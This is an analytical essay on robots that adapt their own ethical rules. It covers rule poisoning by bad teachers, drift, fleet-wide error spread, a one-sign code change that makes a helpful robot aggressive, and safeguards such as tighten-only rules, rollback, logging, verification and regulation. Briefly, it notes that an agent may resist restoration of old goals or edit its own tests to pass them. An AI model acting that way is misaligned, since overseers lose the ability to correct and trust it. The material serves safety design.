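Suppose a diabetic man asks for a biscuit and the robot refuses because of his diet. His visitor objects that the robot should have brought the biscuit because the man asked for it. The robot adds a rule to bring food when someone asks, and ranks it above its rule against giving sugar to diabetics. From then on, it will bring sugary food to any diabetic patient who asks. The robot learns the same rule whether the visitor is kind but uninformed or wants to make the man ill.

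One safeguard is for the robot to check who is speaking and accept moral lessons only from staff. Staff can also be wrong, so the robot could wait until two people independently make the same objection. But it may then repeat a serious mistake, such as leaving someone on the bathroom floor, before a second person objects. As a compromise, the robot could add a temporary restriction after one objection but require more support before relaxing a rule. It should also record who taught it each rule, so that if someone turns out to be unreliable, people can find and remove the rules that person taught it.

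### Drift through many small revisions

A robot's rules can also go wrong gradually, without a bad teacher. Suppose the care robot raises its maximum grip force by 2% after every month without a bruise. Starting from 25 newtons, it reaches about 50 newtons after 35 months. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before would see 35 small changes and might approve them all. The reviewer would notice the problem much sooner by comparing each new version with the last one that people had fully tested.

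Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show mathematically that small errors can compound in a similar way. They take Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent and let it make choices that fall short of the best one by up to ε. In the worst case, the value that the agent fails to attain from step t onwards is

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

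where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent could attain.

The loss can grow over time because the agent discounts later harm, so a loss of f at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × f at the start. An agent that overlooks errors of size ε when it decides how to change itself can therefore overlook a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67.

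Other imperfections do not compound. An agent that always chooses the best action according to a slightly wrong goal or slightly wrong beliefs about the world can lose value, but it has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards. With the same numbers, the formulas give worst-case losses of 0.2 for a wrong goal and about 1.7 for wrong beliefs, however long the agent runs. Careless planning therefore seems to be a more dangerous source of drift than mistaken beliefs.

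These figures are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. Their agent can change anything about itself at any time, and no human can correct it. A hospital can remove both conditions by restricting what the robot may edit and regularly comparing it with a tested version.

### One wrong lesson in a whole fleet

Arkin wanted an adaptor's lessons to spread to all similar robots. In a fleet of 40, the other 39 robots could then learn a sound lesson without each having to bruise someone, but sharing would spread a wrong lesson just as efficiently.

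Suppose a hospital group has 40 robots, each robot receives one objection a week, and 5% of objections are mistaken. A robot that learns alone picks up a wrong lesson about every 20 weeks. If all the robots share what they learn, each picks up two wrong lessons a week, along with 38 sound ones. The proportion of wrong lessons is the same, but every robot now has the same faults, so a nurse who distrusts one robot can't solve the problem by switching to another.

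Developers usually release risky software updates in stages. The hospital could try each lesson on two robots before copying it to the rest. If a wrong lesson raises the bruise rate from 5% to 30%, and each robot lifts 20 patients a day, those two robots will cause about 12 bruises on the first day instead of two, which staff will probably notice.

Staged release is much worse at catching rare harms than common ones. If a lesson causes a robot to injure one patient in 1,000, two robots will take 25 days on average to cause the first injury, and by then the hospital may have copied the lesson to the whole fleet. If all 40 robots used it, the first injury would come after a little over a day on average, but staff would still have to connect it with the lesson. To catch rare harms, the hospital needs to test the lesson on difficult cases before release and pool injury reports from every ward.

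### Turning an ethical robot against its user

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that changing one line of code can make a helpful robot competitive or aggressive. They put two humanoid Nao robots in a small arena where two spots on the floor served as buttons, one for a reward and one for a penalty. One robot played a human who didn't know which button brought the reward, and the other was an assistant that had this information.

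About once a second, the assistant's software went through three steps:

1. It listed five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option. It inferred the human's destination from the direction of movement, and assumed that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.
3. It scored each predicted outcome, and carried out the option with the highest score if the highest and lowest differed by more than 0.2.

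The score for either robot depends on d, its final distance in metres from the incorrect button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores more than 0.99. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed determines whose score counts:

| Score that the assistant maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the incorrect button |
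|---|---|---|
| The human's (ethical) | Does not interfere | Waves and points to the correct button |
| Its own (competitive) | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| The human's, with a minus sign (aggressive) | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

All three robots used the same code to predict what the human would do. The aggressive robot needed that ability as much as the ethical one did, because it had to predict which way the human was going and whether pointing would work. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the abilities a robot needs to be ethical also make it easy to build an unethical one.

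The researchers changed the scoring line themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot would make such a change. The "human" was a machine programmed to obey, and a person might have ignored bad advice. Still, an adaptor that can edit the scoring line could reverse the robot's behaviour with a single minus sign.

In Lekeufack and colleagues' feedback rule, λ usually measures boldness, but in their navigation experiment it measured caution. A programmer who copied the update from one robot to another without changing the signs could accidentally produce a robot that gets bolder after every injury.

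Vanderelst and Winfield consider having robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They also think preventing misuse will take regulation and legislation. Authentication conflicts with adaptation too, since a robot that had learned a good new rule would fail the check until somebody added it to the server.

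Accidental reversals should be easier to catch. Two test cases, one for each behaviour the human can show, would expose both bad versions of the assistant, because each version responds wrongly in both cases. A robot could run a few such tests after every change and return to the previous version if it failed any of them. Subtler changes would take far more test cases to detect.

### Allowing only stricter rules

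Arkin's group relied on a simpler safeguard, which limits the adaptor to tighten-only changes. The adaptor may add prohibitions or remove some of the robot's options, but it may never permit what was forbidden.

Adding a prohibition never permits an action that the robot's rules already forbade. To prove this, let P be the set of actions that the current rules permit in some situation, and let N be the set of actions that the new prohibition forbids. The robot may then choose only actions that are in P and not in N, all of which were already permitted. The same argument applies to each further prohibition, so a forbidden action stays forbidden however many are added.

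The proof holds for new prohibitions but not for every kind of new rule. Arkin's governor also requires an obligation before it lets the robot fire, so adding an obligation could allow the robot to fire at a target it previously could not. A tighten-only adaptor for this governor must therefore not add obligations.

The operator override is a further exception, because the tighten-only proof limits what the adaptor can do to the rules but not what the operator can do. In the slides for his 2010 talk, Arkin joins the override to the governor's test with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. An override therefore permits an action that the rules forbid, and forbids one that they allow.

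The words in the rules also have to keep their meaning. Suppose a rule forbids the firm grip on fragile skin, and the robot updates the software that recognises fragile skin. If the new version misses some patients the old one recognised, the robot may grip them firmly even though the rule is the same. To keep the guarantee, the hospital would have to freeze the recognition software or treat every update to it as a change to the rules.

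### How stricter rules can paralyse a robot

Even when the guarantee holds, the robot may become unable to do its duty. Let D be the set of actions that would fulfil some duty. The robot can fulfil it only if some action is in both D and P, the set of permitted actions. Each new prohibition can shrink P but leaves D unchanged, so the two sets may eventually have no actions in common.

Suppose the robot is holding a man who is halfway out of bed. It can finish the lift with a firm grip, finish it with a soft grip, lower him back, or hold still and call a nurse. Four earlier accidents have each led to a sensible prohibition:

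- no firm grip on patients with fragile skin
- no soft grip on heavy patients
- no lowering a patient whose arm is trapped underneath
- no holding a patient half out of bed

If the man is heavy, has fragile skin and has an arm trapped underneath him, the care robot has no permitted action left. Unlike a weapon, it can't simply do nothing, because its rules also forbid holding still. It will then follow whatever default its programmers chose, perhaps without imagining this situation.

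Wrong lessons make paralysis more likely because a tighten-only robot can never unlearn them. With the figures above, a robot learning alone would collect four wrong lessons in about 80 weeks, while a robot in a fleet of 40 that shares lessons would collect them in two weeks. If each lesson removed a different way to help a patient, the whole fleet could stop working by then.

The adaptor can guard against this by checking, before it accepts a new prohibition, whether the robot would still have a permitted way to fulfil its duties in every situation the adaptor can describe. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as "fragile skin" and "arm trapped", give about a million combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. If the prohibition left the robot with no permitted option in some situation, the adaptor would refer the prohibition to a person and meanwhile use the least harmful fallback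 that people had approved.

This check can find a duty that has become impossible, but it can't show that the remaining option is any good. As with the guilt score, removing one action may push the robot towards a worse one. If the robot can no longer use its soft grip after a patient slips, it may switch to a firm grip that was always permitted but bruises people.

### A fixed core, size limits and rollback

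Designers have at least three alternatives to tighten-only changes, and they can combine them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten-only changes | The adaptor permits something that the rules forbade | The robot becomes unable to help |
| Fixed core of rules | The adaptor changes the most important rules | Bad changes to all the other rules |
| Limit on the size of a change | Sudden large changes in behaviour | Rare but serious errors, and drift if the limit applies only to each step |
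| Rollback to an earlier version | A bad change stays in place after people notice it | Harm before anyone notices |

A fixed core contains a few rules that the adaptor can't edit, such as a ban on grips above 60 newtons or on deleting entries from the log. The adaptor can tighten or loosen all the other rules. This would let the robot learn an exception to the bathroom rule, which it couldn't do if the adaptor could only tighten rules. But people have to get the core right at the start. The more rules they put in it, the more the robot resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, whose goal stays fixed even when that goal is wrong.

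A size limit is difficult to apply because the size of a change is hard to measure. Counting edited characters or lines would be useless, since the minus sign that made the Nao aggressive is a single character. It is better to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored cases and count how many decisions change. A reversed score would change a large share of them, while a narrow exception would change only a few. The new version should be compared with the last one that people approved, because otherwise many small changes could add up to a large one without ever exceeding the limit. Some cases should also count for much more than others, because even one changed decision may kill somebody.

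Rollback can undo both a loosened rule and an excess of prohibitions, so it complements an adaptor that can only tighten rules. Its main weakness is timing, since restoring last week's rules doesn't help patients injured this week, and after a slow drift it may be hard to tell which earlier version was still good. Restoring an older version also brings back whatever fault the change was meant to fix.

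The rollback switch has to be outside the robot's control, because an agent that judges everything by its present goals has a reason to stop people from restoring its old ones. The fixed core and the stored test cases also have to be outside its control. If the adaptor can edit the tests, it can pass them without improving anything.

A reasonable arrangement for a care robot is to let the adaptor tighten rules on its own between reviews, as long as the robot can still fulfill every duty, but to let only people loosen them. An injury often requires a quick restriction, and a rollback can remove a mistaken one. A wrongly loosened rule is harder to put right, because the robot may already have injured someone by the time anyone finds the mistake. However, when a bad prohibition keeps the robot from helping, patients must wait for a person to change it.

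## Who approves, records and tests the change

Even if only people may loosen a robot's rules, someone must decide which people may do so and what they must know before they agree. Arkin's group assigned this task to the responsibility advisor.

### What operators accept before a mission

The prototype that Arkin and colleagues describe takes an operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his or her latest training, and a server checks them.
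2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations to use force one at a time, with news reports of related cases, and the operator accepts each one.
4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that are new or different since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types his or her name to take responsibility for the mission.

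The fourth step deals with adaptation. Operators learn the standing prohibitions in training, so if reviewers add one afterwards, the operators no longer know exactly what the robot will refuse to do. The design requires operators to acknowledge such changes in writing. It also prohibits learned changes to the constraint set C during a mission. The guilt score can still switch off weapons in flight, because that does not change C.

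These requirements address Matthias's worry that nobody can fairly be responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't predict. Arkin and colleagues reply that their adaptor changes only written constraints, which a person can inspect, and that they kept less readable kinds of machine learning out of the ethical components. The reply works for a ban on dropping bombs within 200 metres of a building, but it wouldn't work for a neural network that had learned a new grip after bruising someone, because a nurse couldn't tell from the altered weights how the robot would hold her next patient.

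People can also accept a rule without understanding it, and those who have to tick many boxes may stop reading them. The group's feasibility test doesn't address this. In the test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the advisor displayed the right rules for two missions based on real events. The group left it to later experiments to test whether advised operators obey the laws of war more often.

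### How the override works

The operator override is a switch that reverses the governor's answer on whether the robot may fire:

| Governor's answer | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Off | The robot can't fire |
| No | On | The robot can fire |
| Yes | Off | The robot can fire |
| Yes | On | The robot can't fire |

One person at a console can stop a shot without explanation, but the process for forcing a prohibited shot is meant to be slow. The operator must read an explanation of each prohibition the shot would break and tick it off. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, then sends a separate coded authorisation. The system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues regard the robot from that point as an extension of the soldier, so the people who approved the override are responsible for what it does.

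They did not recommend using this option and thought leaving it out might be wiser. They included it because the philosopher Michael Walzer accepts that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it.

The single switch is dangerous if it stays on while the governor keeps recomputing. Suppose the governor permits a shot and the operator uses the switch to stop it. A few seconds later a school bus drives into the target area, and the governor forbids the shot. The switch is still on, so it reverses that decision too and arms the robot.

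Software could catch this by requiring the second authorisation whenever the result became "can fire", but the published formula does not include this check. Two separate controls would be safer. Arkin described the override roughly this way to Communications of the ACM, with a big red button for "don't shoot" and a different control for insisting on a shot. The robot should hold fire whenever the red button is on. Otherwise, it should fire only if the governor permits it or two people have authorised it.

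### Whether taking responsibility deters abuse

An operator can also override the guilt cut-off. This creates a conflict of interest, because the person who can rearm the robot wants the mission to succeed.

Arkin's answer is deterrence. Operators should think harder about breaking a rule if they have to name it, sign for the decision and know that lawyers will hear about it immediately. He told Communications of the ACM that this would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks. It probably would discourage some, since operators could no longer claim they didn't know they were breaking a rule.

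The second authorisation is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the operator's immediate superior may well have already approved the mission. One of the group's test cases is based on footage of an American helicopter crew that shot three insurgents who were planting a bomb. One survived, wounded, and somebody instructed the pilot to kill him. If that person had also been responsible for the second authorisation, both people would already have agreed. Deterrence also weakens if the lawyers rarely act on the messages they receive, and the group offers no evidence on how often they would.

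A better second approver is someone who gains nothing from the mission. In a hospital, that could be a safety officer who doesn't manage the ward and so isn't left short of staff when the robot stops lifting. But if the officer takes 20 minutes to answer, a patient may spend that time on the floor. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how the robot will handle foreseeable emergencies, and keep the override for the rest.

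### Records that connect a change to its cause

The outside reviewer needs a good record of what the robot did. In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In 2022 they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots.

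An adaptive robot needs more than a flight recorder, because its rules may differ from one day to the next. For the bruised forearm, a useful log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:14 | Lifted the patient in bed 6 with 32 newtons, under rule set 12 |
| 11:40 | A named nurse reported a bruise, which the robot matched to the 08:14 lift |
| 11:41 | The adaptor lowered the maximum grip from 60 to 25 newtons, citing the 11:40 report |
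| 17:30 | A named reviewer limited the change to patients with fragile skin, creating rule set 13 |
| 17:50 | Rule set 13 passed the stored test cases |

A recorder that kept only sensor data would contain only the 32 newtons. The later entries let an investigator trace a rule back to the event behind it, or find every rule that came from a mistaken report. They also name the people involved, which Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) require for military robots in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*. They argue that only people can bear moral responsibility, so every failure must be traceable to a particular programmer, manufacturer, operator or leader.

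No law seems to require an ethical black box. The engineering body IEEE has a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, which covers what accident investigators need. The EU has required crash recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but these store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data, which wouldn't explain why a robot had changed a rule.

When the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 takes effect, machines that change their own behaviour will have to be able to record the safety-related decisions of their software. Manufacturers must ensure that these data last for one year, while logs of the safety software's versions must last for five. The difference matters when behaviour changes slowly. In the earlier example, small monthly increases took 35 months to double the care robot's grip force. An investigator at the end could list the software versions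 but might have the decisions behind only the last 12 increases. The records are also kept only to show the authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation doesn't give an injured patient a right to see them.

### What to prove again after one rule changes

Somebody has to check the new rules before the robot returns to work. Tests cover a sample of situations, but a formal proof can cover every situation in a model. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs in 2016. Their software agent ranks its possible plans by the ethical principles each one would break. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, then confirms that the agent never picks a plan when, according to the information it holds, a more ethical one is available.

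Brutzman and colleagues apply a similar idea to naval robots. They write a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, final failure, or the discovery that continuing would break an ethical constraint. Software then checks that no path through the chart breaks a constraint. They allow loops only with a time limit, so that every mission ends.

A proof of this type applies to the rules in the model, so a new rule can invalidate it. But people don't have to prove everything again. Take the bathroom rule, which the hospital changed to let the robot enter when there are signs of a fall and the person asks for help or doesn't answer. Four yes-or-no facts describe the robot's choice:

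- whether the bathroom is occupied
- whether there are signs of a fall
- whether the person has asked for help or failed to answer
- whether the robot is carrying a patient

These facts give 16 combinations. The old rule forbade entry in the eight where the bathroom is occupied. The new rule permits entry in two of those eight, the ones where the second and third facts are also true, and does not change the other 14. A checker therefore has two new cases to examine, one of which has the robot carrying a patient.

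| Claim proved under the old rule | After the change |
|---|---|
| The robot never enters an occupied bathroom | Now false by design, so replace it with a claim that includes the exception |
| The robot never carries a patient into an occupied bathroom | Prove again, and the proof fails |
| The robot never grips with more than 60 newtons | Keep, if the proof covered every grip in every room |
| The robot is always permitted to call a nurse | Keep, if the proof covered all 16 combinations |

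No rule specifically prohibited carrying one patient into a bathroom where another lies on the floor. The claim was true only because the privacy rule happened to guarantee it. When the proof fails, the reviewers can add "and the robot is not carrying a patient" to the exception and check again. The revised exception permits one new combination.

If a change only removes permitted actions, everything the robot can still do was possible before, so a proof that it never does some harmful thing remains valid. Testers still need to check whether the robot can do its duty. If a change only adds permitted actions, the robot keeps all its old options, but testers need to check every claim that it never does something against the new ones. Claims about which action the robot will choose, such as those in Dennis and Fisher's work, may need checking after either type of change, because a new or missing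 option can alter the choice.

No such proof covers perception. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot understands its situation well enough to notice when it is about to break a constraint. In the bathroom example, a proof can establish that the robot stays out unless it believes somebody has fallen. Only tests with real sounds can show whether it can tell a fall from a dropped shampoo bottle.

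### American rules for weapons that change

The main American policy on testing such changes is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies only to armed systems. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as some supervised defensive systems.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". If the algorithms, missions, environments or targets change so much that the original approval no longer covers the weapon, the senior officials must review it again. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing requirement.

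The directive's testing rules don't mention learning. They require extra tests, as directed by the Pentagon's head of operational testing, for each "new or revised operating state", which the directive defines only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, interprets this to mean that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state. That interpretation is sensible, although the text gives the head of testing some room to decide how much testing is enough.

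If the adaptor in Arkin's helicopter switches off bombs, then missiles, then the gun, the helicopter has four possible states, counting the one with everything on. Engineers can test all four before its first mission, so switching off the bombs in flight need not put it in an untested state. But nobody has tested the helicopter with a prohibition that reviewers write after a strike. The duty to test covers "any further changes", with no exemption for stricter rules.

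The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update to this directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but by early December there seemed to be no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that wanted to update a whole fleet with what one robot had learned would presumably need that approval.

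Other recent American rules both require and limit reviews. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, under which a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. If a language model amended a robot's rules, as in Google DeepMind's experiments, and the rules counted as software, a person would have to approve each amendment. A memo on defences against drones, covered in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, aims to speed up the process. It bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, which is reasonable as long as someone notices such a change.

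Detecting changes that call for more testing may be the weak point. The directive requires monitoring to identify them, but KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that some officials didn't know whether this would happen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent more than 300 projects. Outsiders can't easily learn more, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A defence bill that Congress was considering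 in June would have written some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments meeting at the UN in Geneva had agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

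### European rules for machines that change

A care robot sold in Europe will face the Machinery Regulation from January 20, 2027. Until then the older Machinery Directive applies. (A robot sold as a medical device also has to meet the rules for those.)

The new regulation has specific rules for machines that learn after they leave the factory, which it calls self-evolving behaviour. Such a machine must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, the manufacturer can't certify it without an assessment by an independent body.

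Another provision covers adaptors that don't learn in this sense, such as a guilt score. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This applies to stricter rules as well as looser ones, since an adaptor that switched off lifting while a patient was halfway out of bed would create a hazard.

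The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, when somebody makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider decided on in advance and described in the technical documents don't count as substantial.

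Under the Act, a hospital that made a substantial modification itself would take on the provider's legal duties, so it has a good reason to send a new rule back to the manufacturer instead of letting its own staff install it. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs that help identify such modifications.

These duties don't yet apply to AI built into machinery. Under the 2024 text they start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

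### Which changes need fresh approval

The table below shows how the texts seem to apply to the adaptors described so far. The European column covers a robot that counts as high-risk, once both EU laws have taken effect. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an ethical adaptor, so the entries are only the most natural readings of the texts.

| Change | Armed robot under Directive 3000.09 | Care robot under the EU rules |
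|---|---|---|
| The guilt score switches off an ability in steps that people tested beforehand | No fresh approval | No fresh approval if the provider documented the steps and losing the ability is safe |
| A feedback rule moves a setting within a range that people assessed beforehand | No fresh approval | No fresh approval if the provider documented the range |
| Reviewers add a prohibition that nobody had planned | New tests, but rarely a new senior review | New assessment if it affects compliance |
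| Reviewers add an exception that nobody had planned | New tests, and a senior review if the robot now falls outside its original approval | New assessment if it affects compliance or changes the robot's purpose |
| The robot writes itself a new rule while working | New tests | Prohibited if it could create a hazard, and otherwise treated like a reviewer's change |

These rules depend mainly on whether people assessed a change in advance, whereas the tighten-only safeguard depends on whether the change makes the robot stricter. A tighten-only adaptor can therefore still need new tests. This seems right for a care robot, which can hurt people by refusing to help. It is more cautious than necessary for a weapon, at least when the new prohibition can only stop the weapon from firing.

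Designers can still let a robot react quickly by planning its reactions in advance. A manufacturer could list five abilities that the adaptor may suspend, such as lifting or fast motion, and test the robot with every combination of them switched off. Five abilities give 32 combinations, which is few enough to test. After an injury, the adaptor could then suspend abilities from this list within seconds, without asking anyone.

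Planning works much less well for exceptions. Nobody at the hospital had thought of a man falling in an occupied bathroom, so no manufacturer could have documented the exception he needed. A general statement that the robot "will learn from nurses' complaints" would probably not help, because the AI Act exempts changes that the provider has determined in advance, and the statement doesn't specify any. The robot would have to wait outside the bathroom until people approved the new rule, but it could still call a nurse from the first day if that was already one of its tested actions.
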